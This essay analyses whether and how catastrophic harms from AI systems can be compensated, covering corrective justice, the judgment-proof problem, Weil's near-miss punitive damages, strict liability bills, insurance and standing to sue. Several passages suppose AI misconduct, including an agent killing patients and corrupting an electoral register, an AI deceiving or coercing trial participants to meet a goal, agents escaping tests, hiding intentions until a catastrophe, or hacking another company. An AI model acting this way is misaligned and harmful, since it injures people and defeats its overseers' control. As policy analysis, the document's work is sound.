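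Jules Coleman, in *The Practice of Corrective Justice*, describes corrective justice as the principle that people responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair those losses. Ernest Weinrib, another leading defender of the principle, emphasises that a wrong and its remedy belong to a single transaction between two parties. If someone wrongfully destroys a car, the owner's right to it survives as a claim against that person. This explains why she can claim from them and not from anyone else who could afford to pay.

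Corrective justice does not always require perfect repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from John Gardner. Someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon but is running late. He can no longer keep the promise, but most of his reasons for keeping it still apply, so he should turn up at 12:15. On Gardner's view, a developer that wrongly kills a parent should likewise do the next best thing, which might include supporting the children.

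According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky's 2020 book *Recognizing Wrongs*, they argue that the victim of a wrong gains a power to take the wrongdoer to court. The state owes her this power, which they call civil recourse, because it does not let her take the law into her own hands. They deny that the wrongdoer has a duty to pay as soon as he has injured her. They think that damages should be fair and reasonable, which need not mean enough to make her whole.

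The judges Richard Posner and Guido Calabresi, who founded the economic analysis of tort law, have objected that this principle is too empty to help decide a case. The objection seems right about amounts, since a court cannot work out from "fair and reasonable" whether to award $500,000 or $5 million for a death. The theory is better at explaining why a lawsuit over a death makes sense. Even if no sum can make up for losing a child, the parents can still require the person who killed her to answer for it.

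On either theory, the defendant must have wronged the claimant in particular. If a dealer lies to one customer about a forged painting, and another customer hears the lie secondhand, believes it and buys the painting, the second customer cannot sue the dealer for fraud.

A citizen who loses his own vote can meet this requirement. In *Ashby v White* (1703), an English voter sued an official who had turned him away from the poll. The candidates he supported had won anyway, but the House of Lords upheld his claim because the official had violated his right to vote. Only voters whom the agent removed from the register would have a similar complaint.

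### Goods that cannot be ranked against money

Some philosophers think that certain goods have no exact equivalent in money. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

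The same reasoning applies to damages. The injured violinist might be unable to say whether life with $2 million and no violin was better or worse than her old life. If the two were exactly equal, another $1,000 would make the new life better, but she probably still couldn't say which was better. There may then be no exact value of C, although $50 would clearly be too little and $50 million might clearly be enough.

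Other philosophers describe such cases differently. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so there is no fact about exactly where one career overtakes the other. Ruth Chang thinks that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A court can set compensation without settling this, by choosing a figure between the sums that are clearly too low and those that are clearly too high. The result will be inexact but still useful.

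Raz made a stronger claim about companionship, that a person willing to put a price on it is not capable of that kind of relationship. Someone offered money to leave his spouse for a month will usually be indignant, and Raz did not think this was because companionship is worth more than money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang objects that, on this view, incommensurability depends on which social conventions a person takes part in.

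Raz's claim could extend to elections, since a citizen who asks how much an honest vote is worth in cash may have misunderstood what voting is for. But his example is about selling something, whereas compensation follows a loss that nobody agreed to. A widow who accepts damages for her husband's death has not agreed to exchange his life for money. So the argument is a better reason to stop a company from buying permission to corrupt an election than to refuse compensation from it afterwards.

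James Griffin pointed out that irreplaceable things can still be compared. A child who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate and still be quite sure she prefers the vanilla. Likewise, an election could be irreplaceable and still be commensurable with money. An argument that nobody can compensate for a corrupted election should therefore rely on the lack of a substitute, not on a general claim that elections and money cannot be compared.

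### Five conditions

For compensation to succeed, five conditions have to hold:

- **A claimant.** Someone is entitled to receive the payment, because U measures how well off some particular party is.
- **A measure.** A court can estimate the loss, because otherwise it cannot choose C.
- **A substitute.** Money can buy something that adequately replaces what the claimant lost.
- **A payer.** Someone who is liable has enough money.
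- **Enforcement.** A court has the power to make that person pay.

A loss can meet either the measurement condition or the substitute condition without meeting the other. The Constable painting had a market value but no replacement. If a faulty AI system wipes a household's only recording of a dead grandmother, nobody can say what the recording was worth, but a cousin may turn out to have a copy.

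The table applies the conditions to the hospital-and-register example.

| Condition | Destroyed property | Deaths | Corrupted election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The owners | Relatives and estates, but not the patients themselves | The commission for its costs and removed voters for their votes, but nobody for the election as a whole |
| Measure | Mostly market prices | Lost earnings, but not the lost life | The cost of a new register, but not of an unreliable result |
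| Substitute | Usually on sale | For earnings, but not for the person | None |
| Payer | Doubtful at $20 billion | Doubtful, since the same developer would have to pay | Unclear without a sum |
| Enforcement | Possible if the court has power over the developer | Possible on the same basis | Possible for the commission's costs, but for the election itself there is no sum or recipient |

The property largely meets the first three conditions. A hospital can find out what a new scanner costs and buy one. Goodin suggests that the market makes such losses easy to compensate mainly because owners can replace what they have lost, and only secondarily because it supplies a price. Whether the developer could afford $20 billion does not depend on the nature of the loss.

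Each death causes several losses, some of which meet the conditions. If a 45-year-old patient earned $50,000 a year, spent $15,000 of it on herself and would have worked for another 20 years, her death costs her family $700,000, ignoring interest and pay rises. Money can replace that loss exactly. If she had children, money can also pay for their childcare, but it cannot replace her company. She has also lost the rest of her life, and that loss fails the first condition because she cannot receive anything. The law can let her estate or her relatives claim for it, but this only determines who receives the money and does not compensate her.

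In the election case, the harms that meet the conditions are those to identifiable parties. The commission can recover its $50 million, and a court could compensate each voter the agent removed. If it awarded $1,000 to each of the 80,000 voters, the developer would pay another $80 million. Neither payment would remedy the harm to the election itself.

### The argument that institutional harm cannot be compensated

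This suggests a general argument:

1. Compensation is a transfer to some party that leaves that party as well off as it would have been without the harm.
2. Institutional harm is what is still wrong after every identifiable party has recovered its own losses.
3. A shared institution is not itself a party that money can make better off.
4. Paying citizens does not compensate for institutional harm, because each of them lacks a working institution and money gives none of them a substitute for it.
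5. Nobody else could receive the payment.
6. Therefore, no payment can compensate for institutional harm.

The first premise is a definition, and the second follows from the earlier distinction between institutional harm and the losses of particular parties. The third is plausible because an election, unlike the commission that runs it, has no bank account or plans. The fifth seems safe to assume if "citizens" includes future citizens.

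The fourth premise is the most controversial. Someone who thinks that all harm is harm to persons could imagine a country of 40 million voters in which everyone receives $50,000 and sincerely prefers the money to a reliable election result. Every voter is then fully compensated, and if nobody is worse off than before, it is hard to say what harm remains.

This objection succeeds if ends-displacing compensation counts. The premise is true only of means-replacing compensation, since $50,000 does not give anyone another way to choose a government with their fellow citizens. A more careful conclusion is that no payment can replace what the election did for people, although some payment might in principle leave them all just as well off in other ways.

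Such a payment is very unlikely. It would cost $2 trillion, and if the state paid it, citizens would be compensating themselves through their taxes. The payment would also have to satisfy everyone. If 8% of voters felt about their election as the householders felt about their homes, 3.2 million people would remain uncompensated. The wrongly elected government would also stay in power and could recover all the money through taxes.

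The argument is weaker for institutions such as banking, which matter mainly for what they provide to each person separately. If a small firm cannot borrow, a payment equal to its lost profits might replace most of what a working banking system would have done for it. An official would find it hard to identify all such firms and measure their losses, but that is a practical problem. The argument applies best to elections, courts and other institutions that people value partly because everyone is subject to the same result.

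### Objections

Courts already award damages for deaths, although the money does not bring anyone back. These awards are imperfect but worth having, and one might say the same about damages for a corrupted election.

The comparison leaves out the difference between a loss that is imperfectly compensable, meaning that money makes up for part of it, and one that is not compensable at all. The dead patient's family can recover the $700,000 they would have received from her earnings, and an award of $350,000 would do about half as much. With the election, money can help only with the commission's costs and the removed voters' claims, which are losses to identifiable parties. Doubling those payments would not make the result any more reliable.

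A judgment might still be worth having for other reasons. On the civil recourse view, a voter removed from the rolls who wins a dollar in damages has made the developer answer for what it did to her. That would matter, but it would not compensate the country for a failed election.

Another objection is that money can pay for rebuilding. At $10 a voter, a new election in a country of 40 million voters would cost $400 million. If the developer paid for it and the new vote went well, the country would again have a government its voters chose.

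This is a good reason to make the developer pay, but the new vote would repair the harm, and the money would only fund the vote. If the car owner spends her $12,500 on a trip to Italy instead of a car, she has still been fully compensated, but if the commission spends its $400 million on new offices, the harm to the election has not been repaired. Even a new vote may not repair all of the harm, because a vote in June cannot undo what the wrong government did between January and May.

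The objection does show that compensating for a harm is different from repairing it. Some institutional harms may be easy to repair even if they cannot be compensated. Nobody can bring back a patient who has died, but a court can compensate the family for part of its loss.

A third possibility is for a public body to receive the payment on everyone's behalf, as a trustee might receive money for an injured child. This is the best answer to the problem of finding a claimant. Millions of people would not have to sue, and a legislature could decide which body collects the payment and how to calculate it, perhaps with one of the methods economists use to price public losses.

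But a trustee for a child can spend the money on things that replace what the child lost, such as a wheelchair or a tutor. If the treasury collected $2 billion for the corrupted election, it could cut taxes by $50 for each of the 40 million voters, or build hospitals. Either would be a small amount of ends-displacing compensation. The treasury could instead spend the money on a new vote, but the benefit would again come from the repair.

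Another problem is specific to elections. The government that the attack put in power may control the public body that collects the money. A party that took office only because of the attack would then receive $2 billion in compensation for it. Paying an independent trustee would avoid this problem, but the money still could not substitute for the country knowing who won.

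## Damages when the victims are known but the loss is too large

The families and owners in the hospital-and-register example can prove their losses, but the developer may not have enough money to pay for them. Suppose a court values each of the 2,000 deaths at $10 million. American regulators use roughly that figure for a statistical life, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with a law professor, although courts tend to award less. The developer then owes $20 billion for the deaths and another $20 billion for the property, or $40 billion in total. If it is worth $15 billion and hands over all of it, each claimant receives 37.5 cents on the dollar. A family owed $10 million gets $3.75 million, and a hospital owed $2 million for a scanner gets $750,000.

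Claimants might not get even that much. Part of an AI company's value comes from what investors expect it to earn in future, and they may expect very little from a company whose agent has just killed 2,000 people. If the company has borrowed against its data centres, the lenders can usually take those before the victims get anything.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount for which it is liable. Victims then receive only part of their compensation, but the model is mainly about how people behave before an accident. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a liability of $100,000 than a liability of $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

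Suppose the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is $40 million a year. The developer can lose only $15 billion, so its expected liability is $15 million a year. The people whom the attack might harm bear the other $25 million, and the developer has no financial reason to consider it.

As a result, a developer may run a system that it should not run at all. If the agent earned $25 million a year, the developer would gain $10 million a year on average, even though the expected harm exceeded the earnings by $15 million. The developer may also take too little care. A security team that cost $20 million a year and removed the whole risk would prevent $40 million in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $15 million.

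In Shavell's model, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that much care, and L is the loss. The level of care that is best for society minimises x + p(x)L. A company that considers only its average result, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. The smaller y is, the less the company gains from reducing the risk, and below some level of assets it takes no care.

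The distortion is milder if the developer is liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a safety measure costs $12 million a year and cuts the chance of the attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. The expected harm falls by $30 million, so the developer ought to adopt it. Under strict liability, where a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the measure cuts its expected liability from $15 million to $3.75 million. That saves it $11.25 million, which is less than the measure costs. Under a negligence rule, a developer that adopts the measure owes nothing even if the attack happens. It saves the whole $15 million, so it adopts the measure, but the victims get nothing if the attack happens anyway.

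A negligence rule also requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been. Courts can demand more care than an industry normally takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo that going without it was still a breach of duty. A claimant against an AI developer would have to identify a comparable precaution that the developer failed to take, and for many failures of advanced AI nobody yet knows what that precaution would be.

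Shavell also explains why a judgment-proof company is unlikely to insure itself by choice. A fair premium for $40 billion of cover would be $40 million a year, and $25 million of that would pay for losses the developer would not otherwise have to bear.

### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for the catastrophes they risk, because nobody could collect the damages after a real one. If an AI system caused modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that did not happen.

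His main illustration is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some participants, who fall ill. The system has shown that it will break rules to reach a goal. Its developer was lucky that the goal was only to finish a trial, and probably could not have been sure of that beforehand.

Weil gives the formula in a blog post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant's punitive damages, S, are:

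S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. The last fraction compares EP, the elasticity for this claimant's injury, with EA, the average elasticity for all compensable injuries. Elasticity measures how closely an injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

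Suppose an agent might harm people either by escaping from a test or by misreading invoices, and the developer expects the same amount of ordinary damage from each. If escapes have an elasticity of 1 and invoice errors 0.2, the victim of an escape would receive five times as much in punitive damages as the victim of an invoice error for the same loss. The developer would therefore have more reason to prevent escapes.

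In a simpler case, a developer releases an agent that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million incident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. N is a hundred-thousandth of $10 trillion, or $100 million. CT is a hundredth of $50 million, or $500,000. The smaller incident then happens. There is only one kind of incident, so the last fraction is 1, and the victims together receive:

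$100 million × ($50 million / $500,000) = $10 billion

This is 200 times their compensatory damages. The award has to be so large because the developer pays it in only one case out of 100. On average it pays $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

Weil does not always calculate the award this way. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he supposes that 100 people in the drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, so he awards each person $20 million. That is correct only if the harm to the participants was certain to happen. Applied to the agent, the same method would give $100 million instead of $10 billion. The developer would pay it once in 100 cases, so it would expect to pay $1 million for a risk that imposes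 $100 million of expected harm on others. To make developers bear the whole risk, a court has to use the expected harm for CT, as Weil's own definition requires.

Someone also has to decide which catastrophes are too large to compensate. Weil told the AXRP podcast that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that could buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would face ordinary damages for losses up to that amount, and only larger losses would count towards N.

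The victims of the $50 million incident would receive $10 billion in punitive damages on top of the compensation meant to make them whole. Weil's paper discusses putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. That would not weaken the developer's incentive, because the developer pays the same amount whoever receives it.

### Constitutional limits and the estimate of risk

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer could cause a near miss without either. The Supreme Court has also held that due process limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages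 to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone a catastrophe might have killed.

In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), however, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. Weil argues that the usual reason for punitive damages, that compensation alone would deter too little, applies even without malice. But he does not expect judges to drop the malice requirement themselves. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, made a related argument decades ago, and the courts did not adopt it. Weil thinks a state legislature could abolish the requirement, and that a statute would also reduce the due process problem by giving companies notice of what they might have to pay.

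A second difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests starting with evaluations of the model. If experts think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model is able to cause a certain disaster, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would do so if able, the risk of that disaster is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks of the different disasters gives a minimum for the total risk. The jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have when it released the system, and should not raise the figure just because something later went wrong.

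Some doubt that juries can estimate the size of an AI risk. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a regulator has to make one before the system has failed, with less evidence than a jury would have. He also thinks large errors by individual juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

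Random errors in damage awards can weaken deterrence even when the awards are correct on average, because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth (the judgment-proof problem). Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer worth $15 billion would pay either $1 billion or $15 billion, an average of $8 billion, which is $2 billion less than the correct award.

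Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that punitive damages may be too vague a signal. A company ordered to pay $10 billion for a risk that a jury inferred from a smaller accident may not know what to fix, and it might decide that spending on lawyers is a better investment than spending on safety.

### Catastrophes without warning

Weil's proposal depends on developers expecting near misses. He points out that near misses need not happen, since a developer that expects to pay for them may work hard enough on safety to prevent them all. They could come from systems that fail early because they have narrow goals or do not care about being caught, or from systems that try to take control and fail. But an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its intentions until it succeeded. Weil accepts that if developers can be confident that a catastrophe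 would come without earlier near misses, liability will not deter them enough and governments will need other policies.

Even when warnings are possible, they have to be fairly common for the developer to be able to pay the award. In the example above, the award is $100 million divided by the probability of the smaller incident. If that probability is 1 in 100, the award is $10 billion, which a developer worth $15 billion can pay. If it is 1 in 1,000, the award is $100 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof. The developer can pay in full only if the probability is at least about 1 in 150.

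Another worry is that companies will suppress the smaller incidents that serve as warnings without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil designed the formula to prevent that. If a developer makes the smaller incident ten times less likely but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, each award becomes ten times larger, so the expected payment should stay at $100 million. He acknowledges that this doesn't hold if a developer eliminates the smaller incidents completely.

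A developer can reduce the damages it expects to pay without making a catastrophe less likely. If a developer with $15 billion cuts the chance of the smaller incident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it faces an award of $100 billion but can lose only $15 billion. Its average payment therefore falls from about $100 million to $15 million. Giving more weight to injuries closely connected with the catastrophe would help decide which victims receive more, but it would not give the developer more money to lose.

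None of this reaches the corrupted electoral register. Weil lists election interference among the harms that tort law cannot handle, whatever the damages.

### Strict and vicarious liability

Before victims can collect anything, they have to show that the developer is liable. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, uses the breach of July 2026 to show how hard this can be. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems to do better on a work exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable, even if it had hired and trained him carefully. Vicarious liability does not cover AI agents, because the law does not treat them as employees or as persons who can do wrong, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

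Legislators could extend vicarious liability to AI, but it might not cover the most dangerous cases. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, Weil thinks a developer would be liable for an agent that used unlawful means to do its assigned task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal of its own. If the agent in the hospital-and-register example attacked the hospitals for reasons unconnected with its work, the developer could argue that it wasn't liable because the attack fell outside the agent's assigned task.

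Strict liability avoids that argument. Courts already apply it to people who use explosives or keep wild animals, because these activities remain dangerous however careful people are. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to build a system at all. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether he needed to make the trip or could have driven a smaller car. In a negligence case against a developer, the court would probably also look only at how carefully the company acted.

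The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states in July 2026. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause any of these:

- 100 or more deaths
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property
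- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage that add up over 12 months, whereas California's SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single event. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Companies that only use a model would be exempt from this liability, though not from other laws. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the models. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable for this kind of claim.

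A threshold can make the liability rule depend on a single death. If a model kills 99 people and causes none of the other listed harms, their families have to prove fault under ordinary law, but if one more person dies within the same 12 months, all 100 families can claim without proving it. Under the simpler rule in the Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil describes, the developer is liable if an AI system does something that would be a wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was careless.

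Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win $40 billion from the developer, but a developer with $15 billion still could not pay it in full. The model bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, but it lets victims collect everything from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. If the $15 billion developer had adapted a model built by a company worth $100 billion, the victims could get the full $40 billion from the richer company, which could then ask the other to pay its share. If no richer frontier developer was involved, the victims would still receive 37.5 cents on the dollar.

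Strict liability also makes the judgment-proof problem worse in one respect. Shavell found that a company with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause takes more care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Strict liability therefore works best when combined with a guarantee of payment.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance. If an insurer covered $10 billion on top of the developer's $15 billion, victims of the $40 billion attack would receive 62.5 cents on the dollar. At a fair price, the policy would cost the developer $10 million a year. The developer would also still face $15 million a year in expected liability, so it would bear $25 million of the $40 million in expected annual harm.

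The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If extra inspections or better training would not lower the premium, the company may not pay for them, since the insurer will cover any accident. Without the policy, the company would at least risk losing its own $200 million. Requiring developers to hold enough assets to cover the worst case would avoid this problem, but it would also shut out small companies that could easily afford to pay for the average harm they cause.

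*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a liability system modelled on the one for American nuclear power. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for disasters and near-disasters. It would be the only party victims could sue, its liability would have an upper limit, and it would have to insure against that liability. Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so setting the limit at $40 billion and requiring insurance for that amount would more than double what the $15 billion developer could be made to pay. Trout doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects that it would mostly lead them to do less.

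He also thinks insurance corrects for the tendency of the most optimistic company to go ahead. Suppose the real chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and five companies each estimate it. The company that thinks it is 1 in 10,000 is the most likely to build the system. If it has to buy insurance, its premium depends on the insurer's estimate instead of its own.

Besides setting prices, nuclear insurers pooled their money, sent engineers to inspect plants, and shared the results with the operators. The operators also formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which did its own inspections. When one utility ignored its warnings, the Institute sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly, because disasters are too rare for them to set prices from past claims. Weil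 objects to the nuclear model because nuclear engineers understood fairly well what made a reactor safe, while he thinks nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. He therefore thinks developers should bear the risk of the largest losses instead of passing everything above a limit to the public.

Insurers may also refuse to cover these losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has required since 2023 that its cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers can still write special policies for AI developers, but both changes reflect a fear of many large claims at once, which a flaw in one widely used model could cause.

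### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the state insure losses too large for private insurers and charge each developer a fee, based on the risk, before it trains a frontier model. For the 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, a fair fee would be $100 million. The average payment under Weil's proposal is the same, but under Trout's the developer would pay whether or not a near miss occurred, so it would save nothing by suppressing the warnings.

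Setting the fee is the hard part. American nuclear operators once paid for government cover according to each plant's maximum power output, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Weil objects to taxing AI models by size for a similar reason, since one model may be much more dangerous than another of the same size. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If the experts expect 10% of the group to put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and 30% do, those who gave that answer receive a bonus. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too.

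Developers would still gain by understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring each company's answers when setting its own fee and making sure that most respondents are independent. He admits that the method needs more testing. It also rewards experts for unexpected agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened. If most experts shared the same mistake, the survey would reproduce it. Weil and Trout disagree mainly about when anyone can measure the risk. Weil would wait until a system's failure has revealed something about it, while Trout thinks that experts together already know enough to set a price.

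### Liability shared among developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Similarly, when an insurer fails in many American states, the other insurers pay its customers' claims up to a limit. In the hospital-and-register example, the developer would pay its $15 billion and the other frontier companies would cover the remaining $25 billion. A formula would set each company's share according to its risk, so a company with a fifth of these other companies' combined risk would pay $5 billion.

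The developer's expected payment for the attack would still be $15 million a year. Its rivals would bear the other $25 million, which would give them a reason to watch the developer and share safety tools with it. The rivals also know much more about AI than most regulators. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that the companies could agree on safety standards, although companies that meet to discuss safety might also find it easier to agree on prices.

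A company might take more risks if it knew that others would pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company spend all its own money first, so that it has as much to lose as before. He notes that this could bankrupt a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, and considers a lower threshold combined with loans that the company would have to repay.

The industry's total wealth still limits what victims can receive. Friedman mentions an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Damages from an AI-assisted pandemic of that size would far exceed what the responsible company could pay, and the pandemic would probably also reduce the value of its competitors.

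Countries could pool their money too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents combines at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member states together. That €1.5 billion would cover less than a twentieth of the $40 billion loss. An international AI fund could be larger, and it would help victims in countries that have no frontier developer to sue. But its members would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how much to pay for each level of severity.

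The table compares what the main arrangements would do about the $40 billion attack, assuming that premiums and fees are fair and everyone involved can pay.

| Arrangement | Victims receive | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone, strict or for proven negligence | $15 billion | $15 million |
| Liability with a compulsory $10 billion policy | $25 billion | $25 million |
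| Trout's nuclear model, with a limit of $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 million |
| State cover for the whole loss, with a risk-based fee | $40 billion | $40 million |
| Friedman's shared liability | $40 billion | $15 million, plus a share of its rivals' risks |

### When no claimant or court survives

Some catastrophes would leave survivors but no court able to enforce a judgment. If a defence minister used AI systems to seize power, the judges might keep their jobs but be unable to make him or his supplier pay anyone. In the extreme case of human extinction, everyone alive at the time would be a victim with a loss of their own, but no one would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay it, and money would be useless.

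Liability after the event therefore gives a company no more reason to avoid causing human extinction than to avoid anything else that would bankrupt it. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion, even without counting future generations. The project is a bad bet for the world, but it may look like an excellent one to the developer's owners and staff, who would bear only a tiny part of the loss.

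Any financial deterrent has to reach the company before the catastrophe, through punitive damages for a near miss or a fee for the risk. Trout observes that a government is as judgment-proof as a company when the harm is extinction. If it charged the developer $80 billion and promised to compensate the victims, nobody could claim the compensation, so the fee would in effect be a tax on dangerous projects.

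Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a rule that gives more public money to projects with many separate backers. Under the usual version of this rule, the state would add $72 million to a project that received $1 million from each of nine developers, but nothing to a project that received $9 million from one developer.

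## Legal claims for harm to the public

In the hospital-and-register example, nobody would question the right of the families of the dead to sue. But if a citizen whose own name stayed on the register sued the developer over the ruined election, an American federal court would probably dismiss his case without examining what the developer did, because he could not show that the attack had injured him in particular.

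### Standing to sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. The US Constitution gives federal courts power only over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant must have a personal stake in the case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court required a concrete injury that the claimant has suffered or is about to suffer, that was caused by the defendant's conduct, and that a ruling would likely help remedy. Two members of an environmental group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-funded projects threatened endangered animals, and hoped to go back. The Court held that this hope was not enough because they had made no plans to return.

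A lawsuit over a grievance that all citizens share usually fails too. In *Lance v. Coffman* (2007), four Colorado voters complained that a court, instead of the legislature, had drawn the state's congressional districts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because their only complaint was that officials had not followed the law, which any other citizen could have claimed.

A large number of victims does not by itself defeat a claim. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let a group of voters sue for information about a lobbying organisation's political spending. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but each could have used it to decide how to vote.

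If the agent in the example removed 80,000 voters from the register, each of them could probably sue, and so could the candidates. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Court allowed a congressman to challenge the counting of postal ballots that arrived after election day, because a candidate has a personal stake in how officials count the votes. A citizen who voted without difficulty probably could not sue, because he shares his complaint with the whole country.

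The rule has a sensible purpose because, if anyone who disliked a policy could challenge it in court, unelected judges would decide questions that voters had elected politicians to settle. The usual advice to citizens with a general grievance is to vote for someone else, but voting does little to help when the grievance is that the election itself was corrupted.

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident who campaigns for AI safety, came up against the rule when he sued OpenAI in federal court in 2025. He asked the court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he warned that AI could disrupt a substantial portion of the state's professional jobs within five to seven years and could misuse Hawaiian cultural knowledge. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*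 (2025), a summary of the ruling, Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The judge disagreed and dismissed the case, but let him rewrite four of his five claims.

MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also argued that Hunt's public nuisance claim failed because the law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company again argued that October that feared future harms are not an injury, and said that banning it from Hawaii would not prevent them anyway. The second argument is fairly persuasive, since a chatbot can affect a Honolulu accountant's job even if only her competitors on the mainland can use it.

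### Ways round the rule

In 1535, English judges discussed who could take legal action against someone who blocked a public road. The Crown could prosecute him because he had wronged everyone who used the road, but letting each traveller sue as well would lead to endless lawsuits. One of the judges, Anthony Fitzherbert, thought a rider who fell at night into a trench across the road should still be able to sue. His view prevailed, and it is still roughly the rule for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Public officials can sue to have the nuisance removed, but a private person can sue only if he suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, such as a broken leg rather than a delay.

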